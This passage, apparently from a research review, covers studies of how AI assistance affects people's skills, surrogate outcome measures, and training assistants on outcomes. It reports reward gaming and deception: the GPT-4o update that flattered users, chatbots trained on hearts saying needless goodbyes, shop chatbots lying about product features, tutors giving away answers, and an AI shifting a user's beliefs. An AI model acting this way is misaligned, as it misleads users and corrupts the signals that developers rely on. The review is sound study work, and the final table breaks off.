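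Programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing requests. However, all 26 programmers with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

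Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study the code. Someone who expects to maintain a program for years might read it more carefully.

In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, similar tests of unaided skill can easily end up measuring whether participants follow the rules.

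### Giving up sooner

People who lose access to an assistant may also stop trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans for three online experiments. Some participants had a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the solution to each problem, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". After five to twelve problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

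| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large, because more weak performers stayed in the AI group. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a pretest that everyone took without AI, and the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

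A gap of 6 points is still surprising after about ten minutes with an assistant. But participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the tool. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with daily use.

There is less evidence about people who have used AI at work for months. After clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, the detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that this compares two periods, so another change between them could explain the fall.

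### Experiments that found gains or no harm

Other people have learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half of the rooms, chosen at random, could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On an unannounced test a week later, their lead was 3.9 points, which could be chance (p = 0.068).

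Both groups spent about the same time on the work, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. In many other settings, people can use AI to finish early, and they may then learn less because they study less. Cheating explains part of the gain on the first test. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to admit breaking the rules on that test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

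Cruces and colleagues removed the assistant immediately after participants had answered the imaginary boss's email. People who had used it explained the cause of the business problem no worse than the others, and among less educated participants, those who had used it did 0.17 standard deviations better. But the questions were about the same problem, so participants may have remembered the AI's diagnosis without becoming better at making one. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a law experiment in which participants who had used AI to synthesise legal materials also did better on a later analysis without it. The researchers suggest that AI gave them a better foundation for the later work.

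The lasting effect of using AI may also depend on experience. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted with AI and later worked without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI then outperformed those who had not. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but their scores were more often poor or good, so some may have learned from AI while others let it do the work. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found similarly uneven results among 179 students who studied a technical subject for three days. Students with ChatGPT did better on average, but those who were poor at questioning and checking it gained little or did worse.

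Contractor and Reyes also found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, so the losses in the Turkish school and among the programmers are not typical. But the average mixes ordinary chatbots with tutors designed for teaching, and the evidence is growing quickly. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March.

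An AI tutor designed for a course can still lower students' grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, who taught 2,379 students, either to offer a tutor based on their own course materials or to teach without it. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor when comparing sections of the same course, and 0.29 lower across all courses, though the second estimate had weaker statistical support. Students with the tutor also took part less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. If those activities counted towards the grade, some of the drop may reflect missed work rather than weaker knowledge. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts a college study that found this pattern with another study in which struggling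 middle-school pupils seemed to benefit from a little maths practice with AI.

### Explanations and finished answers

Much of the variation seems to depend on whether people use AI to understand the work or to avoid it. In the table, the plain chatbot in the Turkish school represents AI that gives finished answers, although pupils could also ask it to explain.

| Later test without AI | Finished answers | Hints or explanations | No AI | Who decided how people used AI |
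|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils' exam score | 26.7 | 31.7 | 32.1 | The researchers, at random |
| Americans' problems solved (second fractions experiment) | 65% | 76% | 77% | The users |
| Programmers' quiz score | 39% | 65% | 67% | The users |
| Undergraduates' test after a week, compared with no AI | −0.24 SD | +0.24 SD | 0 | The users |

In three of the four rows, people who received hints or explanations did about as well as people without AI. Explanations may therefore prevent a loss more often than they produce a gain.

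When users chose how to use the assistant, differences between the groups may reflect the kind of person who asks for an explanation. In the fractions experiment, those who reported not using the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, more than any other group, but they were probably unusually motivated. The groups can also be very small. Only four programmers delegated all the code, seven asked only about concepts, and a few undergraduates had ChatGPT do the work for them.

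Experiments that steer people towards one way of using the same tool give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them, encouraging people to work with the AI instead of handing it the task raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, written guidance led people to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam results, so less copying alone may not be enough to raise scores.

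A finished answer isn't always harmful either. Two programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. They averaged 86% on the quiz, though two people are too small a sample to prove much.

The charity could test this with new advisers. For a random half, the assistant would ask for the adviser's own grounds of appeal before showing a draft. After six months, all the new advisers would prepare an old case under supervision without the assistant. Advisers could also learn from drafts without being prompted, as the call-centre agents who stayed faster during outages seem to have done.

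### When an early measure can replace a late one

An outcome can take six months to appear, and a tribunal's decision can take longer, so an evaluator may rely on an early measure, called a surrogate. AI has made homework scores, a common surrogate for learning, a bad predictor of it.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months and compared those who started using AI at different times. AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%. But scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months, and scores in the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%. The full loss in entrance exams took about two years to appear. The pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them may account for some of these changes. Still, a school could have seen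 signs of the problem within months by tracking the monthly exams, but not by tracking homework.

Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks. Users who spent as long on it as pupils without AI lost little. Before AI, a high homework score usually meant that a pupil had worked through the problems. It became weaker evidence of this once a chatbot could produce the same score.

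For a surrogate to be valid, the assistant must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and the link between the surrogate and the outcome must stay the same. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a version of this condition for medical trials in 1989. If *S* is the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, an evaluator who learns the link from past data needs

average *Y* given *S*, with the assistant = average *Y* given *S*, without it = average *Y* given *S*, in the past data

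The first equality fails if the assistant changes the outcome in a way the surrogate does not capture, as when a pupil gets a high mark without doing the thinking. The second fails if circumstances have changed since the evaluator collected the data, for example because the exam has become harder.

People's scores with AI are often poor predictors of what they can do alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people playing a board game with AI finished with more discs than people without it (27 against 22). But those who scored higher with AI tended to score lower in later rounds without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people also consistently performed better with AI than they did later without it.

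Supervision can change what a score means. After ChatGPT's release, students on an online maths course appeared to do better on word problems when unsupervised but did worse when supervised, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). Records of how people use AI have a related weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that they capture how people use existing skills much better than how people form new ones.

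The link between an early measure and a later outcome can also differ between groups. Yao studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, stronger signs were associated with slower improvement among most users. Among recent entrants who had reached the finals of an in-person contest that bans AI, a shift towards the same pattern was associated with higher team scores. Yao could not observe who used AI, and the second result is statistically borderline. Still, a training company that relied on the link found in one group could easily make wrong predictions about the other.

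### The heart drugs that worked on the surrogate

The classic failure of a surrogate comes from cardiology. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them, believing this would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Its researchers admitted patients only after checking that a drug suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to keep taking encainide or flecainide, or to switch to a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The researchers had already stopped this part of the trial because of the deaths.

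The drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats, the early measure, in every patient who entered the trial. Extra beats do predict death, but partly because they are a sign of heart damage, which suppressing them does not repair. The drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, an effect that a count of extra beats did not reveal. Discovering this required a trial that counted deaths, because measuring the correlation between extra beats and death more precisely would not have shown it.

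### The surrogate index

One early measure is unlikely to capture everything an assistant does. In 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the late outcome. The evaluator first takes past cases for which both the early measures and the late outcome are known, and fits a model that predicts one from the other. In the new experiment, she records only the early measures and uses the model to calculate a predicted outcome for each person. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is her estimate of the late effect:

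estimated effect = average *h*(*S*) with the assistant − average *h*(*S*) without it

Here *S* is the set of early measures and *h*(*S*) is the average outcome of past cases with those measures.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to predict the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years of data, because the index leaves out much of the chance variation in later employment.

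The charity could build a simple index based on whether an appeal reaches the tribunal on time. In its past cases, on-time appeals win 55% of the time and late ones 25%. Without the assistant, advisers file 70% of appeals on time, so the average predicted win rate is 0.70 × 55% + 0.30 × 25% = 46%. In a trial, the assistant raises on-time filing to 80%. The average predicted win rate rises to 0.80 × 55% + 0.20 × 25% = 49%, a gain of 3 percentage points.

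If the charity measures on-time filing instead of wins, it doesn't have to wait nine months for decisions. It also needs fewer cases: about 340 per group to detect a rise in on-time filing from 70% to 80%, compared with 4,400 to detect a 3-point rise in wins.

But suppose the assistant gets letters out on time by making them generic. It leaves out details that persuade a tribunal, such as a client's account of what happens when she climbs the stairs, and on-time appeals now win only 50% of the time. The true win rate is then 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 25% = 45%. The index predicts a gain of 3 points, but the assistant has lowered the win rate by 1 point. The benefit disappears once the win rate for on-time appeals falls to 51.25%, less than 4 points under its old level.

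The prediction can fail even if the letters are as good as before. As with the extra heartbeats, lateness may be partly a sign of a weak case. Some appeals may be late because the client's doctor never sent a report, and filing on time does not produce one. If the extra 10% of appeals now filed on time still win only 25% of the time, the overall win rate stays at 46%.

### Following some cases to the end

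The charity can check whether the index is right by following some of its cases until the tribunal decides them. Suppose the letters have become generic as described, and the charity follows 800 appeals from the group with the assistant, which is a quarter of a normal year's cases.

| Appeals with the assistant | Number | Wins the index predicts | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 640 | 352 (55%) | 320 (50%) |
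| Late | 160 | 40 (25%) | 40 (25%) |
| All | 800 | 392 (49%) | 360 (45%) |

The 95% interval for the actual win rate runs from about 41.6% to 48.4%, which excludes the predicted 49%. A sample of 200 would have been too small, because its interval would extend about 7 points either side of the result. A sample that size could reliably detect only a shortfall of about 10 points or more.

The charity should also track some appeals prepared without the assistant. If those also win less often than the index predicts, the tribunal has probably become stricter, and the assistant may not be the cause. With 800 appeals in each group, the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, so this comparison can detect only a serious failure.

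The table also cannot show whether on-time appeals fell short because the assistant's letters were worse or because the extra on-time cases were weak. If the letters were fine and the extra cases were weak, the charity would expect 328 on-time wins, close to the 320 it saw. A lawyer could help tell which explanation is right by comparing letters from both groups without knowing which ones the assistant drafted. If the assistant's letters contain fewer details about the client, the charity can add the amount of client detail to the index, as long as its old files contain enough letters to show how such details relate to winning.

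It would then need to repeat the check on a new sample whenever the assistant changes substantially, because a new version may affect appeals in ways that the index does not capture. Repeating the check is even more important if the developer trained the new version to raise the index itself.

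## Using outcomes as a training signal

To train an assistant, a developer needs a reward signal, which is a score the model learns to increase. The charity's supplier could use the surrogate index or the tribunal's decisions as this signal. For conversation and advice, developers have relied heavily on people's opinions of answers. Some researchers are now trying to reward consequences instead, though most of these have so far been simulated.

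### How opinions become a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose the supplier shows advisers two drafts of the same letter and asks which they prefer. From thousands of these choices it builds a scoring program, called a reward model. If *d* is draft A's score minus draft B's, the supplier adjusts the program until the formula

chance that an adviser prefers A = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*))

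fits the choices as closely as possible. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.

Training then makes high-scoring drafts more likely. It usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything people compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

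### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users.

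OpenAI believes that the clicks and the other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The other changes included how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that separates the effects.

OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released the update. The trial tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. It therefore partly repeated the new training signal, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them.

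OpenAI said in its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret an answer, but not when they stay satisfied with a bad one.

### Training a chatbot to win hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta varied the strength of such a signal while keeping the rest of the training the same. The signal was based on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot, which users attach to about one response in 1,000. They trained a reward model on a million responses, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a response would receive one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

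They then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had the same weights on helpfulness and safety, but different weights on predicted hearts. They tested the versions live on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
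| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version trained with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had typed something unclear. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. That could be harmful in a medical conversation, since Bean and colleagues found that users often leave out symptoms until someone asks.

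The 28% rise amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The correlation of 0.95 comes from versions that nobody had trained to win hearts. It shows that the reward model could rank ordinary chatbots, but it is little evidence of how the model would rank one trained to exploit its mistakes, which is where Goodhart's law applies. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

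Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Continued use matters to Meta, but people can keep returning to a chatbot that does them no good. The researchers favoured the smaller weight to limit the gaming. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a needless goodbye would get no reward.

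### Rating an answer after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, kept ratings but moved them to a later point. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main setting, an online shop sells three versions of a product. Its chatbot can see all their features, but the customer has to ask. Training data comes from four steps:

1. A language model plays a customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and talks to the chatbots of two shops.
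2. The customer decides what to buy at each shop, if anything.
3. A model simulates the consequence, so the customer learns whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer says which shop gave better service, and that choice trains the chatbot in the usual way.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step, so the customer compares the shops while still hoping that the television is the right one.

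The researchers also gave every decision a utility, which they used to judge the chatbots but not to train them. Suppose a buyer needs an 8K television and the cheapest one costs $800. If she pays $1,000 for an 8K set, her utility is 800/1,000, or 0.8. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a set without 8K scores −1.

The difference between the two kinds of feedback comes down to whose beliefs enter the calculation. Let *a* be the customer's decision, *s* a possible set of facts about the products, and *U*(*s*, *a*) the utility of that decision if those are the facts. Adding up over all the possibilities gives, in simplified form,

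foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *a*)

hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *a*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the probability the customer assigns to *s* after talking to the chatbot, and *P*(*s*) is the probability the simulator assigns to *s* without access to the conversation.

Suppose another shop has no 8K televisions. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it falsely claims that one set has 8K, and she is 90% sure that she has found the cheapest suitable television, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The simulator has the true specifications, so the hindsight value is −1. Lying therefore scores higher than honesty under immediate feedback but lower under hindsight.

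Raising false hopes changes *b* but not *P*. The chatbot can increase the hindsight value only by leading the customer to a better decision. This remains true if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

The protection is incomplete when customers learn only about the item they bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. In one example, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models have them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight tells her that only the $950 model qualifies, so she buys it. Her utility is 770/950, or 0.81, but she has no reason to mark the chatbot down, because the racks do adjust and she never learns that the cheaper model has them too. Showing customers the details of all three products afterwards would fix this, though real customers rarely get that much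 information.

### What hindsight changed

Liang and colleagues trained small open models on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with partial hindsight. Satisfaction scores range from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
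| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, though they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. Utility in the reward-model runs was still positive, at 0.12, even when the researchers simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

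The researchers then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback or one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After learning whether the item met their requirement, buyers could return it. All participants then rated the service again.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
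|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have found no meaningful difference between a chatbot that usually misled buyers and one that usually didn't.

This is the clearest evidence that the timing of a rating can change what a model learns, but the setting suits the method unusually well because each customer made one choice, which could be checked against a table of specifications. The participants spent no money of their own, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than current assistants.

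In a basic check across ten scenarios, the simulated shoppers preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people every time, and their purchases matched people's 95% of the time. That is encouraging for a choice among three products, but simulated patients did much better than real ones in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment. The charity's supplier would also have to simulate a tribunal, for which there is no table of right answers. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with several stages.

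### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A clarifying question is unlikely to earn a high rating on its own, because its value appears only when the user replies. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each answer by simulating the next few turns of conversation, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who has a goal, such as writing an article. The conversation's score combines the quality of the finished work with another model's judgement of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and cost.

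In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. The untrained model guesses what she wants and writes code that removes common words she needed. The trained model first asks about her preferences, then writes code that passes every test.

The training improved Llama-3.1-8B's results on hard maths problems, which it worked on with a simulated user. It solved 16.5% of them, compared with 12.5% when it was instructed to ask questions before the training. The training also made the model ask too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

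Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the models. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The researchers did not check what happened to the documents afterwards, such as whether a personal statement helped anyone get a place on a course.

### Tutors rewarded for what students do next

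Developers can test the outcome of tutoring quickly, because a student can attempt a problem right after the lesson. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), a model of student behaviour predicts whether each possible tutor message will lead to a correct reply from the student, and the tutor learns from the better messages. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewards the tutor if a simulated student can solve the problem after the conversation. In both cases the tutor can score well by giving away the answer, so the researchers added separate measures of good teaching.

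Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to build a test that copying would not help with. Their simulated student, a small Llama model, attempts a new version of the problem 16 times before the lesson and 16 times after it. For the second test, the software hides everything the tutor said and leaves only the student's own words. When the student improves, the reward is based on

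gain = (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

where *p* and *q* are the shares of correct attempts before and after. A rise from 40% to 55% gives 0.15/0.60, or 0.25.

Even with this test, the smallest tutor gave away the solution in 61% of lessons. When Macina and colleagues added a fixed penalty for any lesson in which the tutor stated something false or gave away the solution, the share fell to 31%. The simulated student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the penalty and 0.25 with it. The student improved about as much by copying a solution into its own notes as by working one out, so rewarding the gain alone did not discourage the tutor from giving away answers.

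The test also covered only one problem, which affected what the tutor learned. After training, requests for students to justify their reasoning rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's moves, and the tutor stopped setting them work to do alone. Independent work helps students over many problems, so the tutor got no reward for it in a test that ended after one.

No real students took part, and a simulated student cannot get bored or forget the lesson overnight. *StudentSim* (2026) uses a somewhat more realistic simulator, trained on real chess students' records. The tutor received a higher reward when its advice led the simulated student to replace a bad move with a better one. In a small proof of concept, training with this simulator produced a better tutor than training with GPT-5.4 as the student.

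A narrower use of reinforcement learning has been tested with a real exam. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes a five-month high-school trial in which software chose the difficulty of each student's next exercise alongside an AI tutor. Those students did better on an unassisted final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. But the software learned from students' activity during practice, and the exam was used only to check the result.

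### Learning from events and finished jobs

Forecasting allows a model to learn from real events without waiting long. In Han, Zhang and colleagues' *FutureWorld* (2026), a model receives about 500 questions each evening, such as whether tomorrow's high in Dallas will fall in a certain range. It searches the web and gives a probability for each. The system stores its searches and its answer, looks up the outcome the next evening, and trains the model with the reward

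−(*p* − *z*)²

where *p* is the forecast and *z* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't, so a model does best on average by stating its true belief.

Over eight days of training, three small open models became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. This shows that a model can learn from delayed real outcomes. Forecasting is still easier than giving advice, because tomorrow's temperature doesn't depend on whether a user understood the forecast or acted on it.

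*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether an assistant can learn from pass or fail results after release, without retraining. After each job, the assistant wrote a short lesson into an external memory, which it could search the next time. The jobs were 97 simulated requests from bank customers, each attempted four times.

With no memory, Mistral Large completed 6.4% of attempts. A pass-or-fail verdict after each job raised this to 10.3%, and showing the model the correct actions after each failure raised it to 17.0%. Corrections also raised the completion rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%. A "fail" verdict let the model record what to avoid but not what to do instead. A lost appeal gives the charity this kind of verdict, and the tribunal's written reasons would be closer to a correction.

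The test repeated the same 97 requests, with some variation in the simulated customer's wording, so it measures learning on recurring requests. The verdicts were always correct, which a deployed assistant could not rely on. The researchers ran each condition once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

### A better daily score and a lower profit

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler where an AI agent does the buying for 90 days. If the agent delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant may order less for weeks afterwards. Emergency stock costs about two and a half times the normal price.

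Bansal and colleagues first tried a simple reward that scored how well the agent restocked onions each morning. Training raised that score, but profit over the 90 days fell. The score left out the rest of the business. Products on the same truck share a delivery fee, old stock spoils, and money spent on onions cannot be spent on anything else. They do not report how much profit fell.

The agent was then trained with a reward based on the result of the whole period. On a business it had not seen in training, it still lost an average of $4,495 over 90 days, compared with $5,984 for the same model without the training. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval for the effect of training runs from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better. The change in behaviour was clearer, as the agent cancelled its protection for restaurant orders an average of once per period,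 down from 5.8 times.

| Work | What earned the reward | Where the outcome came from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A preference stated after the purchase | Simulated shop | Regret of 23% among real people, against 64% |
| Wu and colleagues | Finished work, engagement and brevity | Simulated user | More problems solved; real users 10.4% faster |
| Macina and colleagues | Success on a new problem | Simulated student | More requests for reasoning; no test on real students |
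| *FutureWorld* | Accurate probabilities | Real events | Better forecasts over eight days |
| Tablan and colleagues | No reward; lessons saved after a verdict | Simulated bank | Success up from 6.4% to 10.3% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Profit above an earlier run's | Simulated business | $1,489 better, with an interval that includes zero |

Only the forecasting models learned from real events, and those events did not depend on anyone using the forecasts. None of these projects trained an assistant on how its advice affected real people.

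### Delay, noise and missing results

For example, a tribunal takes months to decide one of the charity's appeals, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model that wrote the letter. The old letters are still useful for training, but the new model may make mistakes that none of them contain. Developers can choose outcomes that arrive sooner, as *FutureWorld* does with questions that resolve the next day, but they then risk removing help whose benefits come later, as happened with the tutor's independent work.

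Outcomes are also a noisy guide to the quality of any single answer. Suppose a better way of writing letters raises the win rate from 46% to 49%, and similar cases are paired, one with each kind of letter. The appeal with the better letter wins and the other loses in 26.5% of pairs (0.49 × 0.54). The reverse happens in 23.5% (0.51 × 0.46), and in the remaining half both appeals have the same result. So when the results differ, the appeal with the better letter wins only 53% of the time. The charity's 3,200 appeals a year would make 1,600 pairs, about 800 of them with different results, while Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for a much simpler task. A lawyer who could pick the better letter 70% of the time would provide a far stronger signal per comparison, but would be judging only the letter.

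Some results never arrive. *FutureWorld* could not find an answer at the scheduled time for an average of 36% of its questions, and left them out of training. This can skew training because postponed and cancelled events are not a random sample; random gaps would do little harm. If the charity's clients who give up were left out, training could reward discouraging letters, since the people who drop out may be those with the weakest cases. The supplier would need to count a dropped case as a loss, as the charity does in its trial.

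### Which answer deserves the credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps contributed to an outcome. Before a client wins her case, the assistant may have summarised her file, suggested what evidence to request and drafted three letters. The adviser may have edited the last letter, and a doctor's report may have decided the case.

The simplest approach gives every step the same reward, as Macina and colleagues do with all of a tutor's messages in a lesson. Good and bad messages in a lesson then get the same reward, so training needs many lessons to distinguish them. Wu and colleagues instead judge each answer separately by simulating what would follow it.

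Bansal and colleagues use replay. They return the simulated business to a particular morning between day 60 and day 85 and let the agent finish the period four times, with the same chance events each time. Everything before that morning is identical, so differences in profit must come from what the agent did afterwards. A run scores 1 if it beats the profit of an earlier run from the same morning and 0 if it doesn't. Each run's credit is

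(its score − the average score)/the average score

If one of the four runs succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful run receives +3 and each of the others receives −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, as happened in half of the 16 groups, that morning provides no training signal.

The researchers also tried using profit in dollars as the reward. A crashed run counted as a loss of about $65,000, so any run that finished looked excellent by comparison, even if its profit was more than $3,000 below the earlier run's. In the same 16 groups, the share of runs that finished fell to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% with pass-or-fail rewards.

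A real appeal can't be replayed, but the supplier can randomise one step of it. For each case, the assistant could prepare one draft that opens with the medical evidence and another that opens with the client's daily life, and the adviser would receive one of them at random. Over many cases, a difference in win rates would be due to the opening rather than the adviser or the doctor. But a 3-point difference is as hard to detect here as in the charity's own trial, so testing this one choice would take nearly three years.

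## Risks of training on outcomes

Even if the charity's supplier had plenty of prompt, complete results to train on, training would reinforce whatever behaviour raised the measured result, whether or not it helped clients. The supplier might also have picked a result that clients do not want, or collected the data in a way they would object to.

### Changing people instead of helping them

Suppose the supplier asks clients how satisfied they are after the tribunal's decision and rewards the assistant for high scores. The assistant could raise the scores by winning more appeals, or by warning every client that appeals nearly always fail, so that even a small award is a pleasant surprise. Waiting for the decision does not prevent the second approach, because the warning lowers clients' expectations even though they know what they received.

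In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when an AI can change what people want. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100, but a single exposure makes him a believer who rates it at +100. The total for three exposures depends on which of Bob's views count.

| Views that count | Ratings of the three exposures | Total |
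|---|---|---|
| His original views | −100, −100, −100 | −300 |
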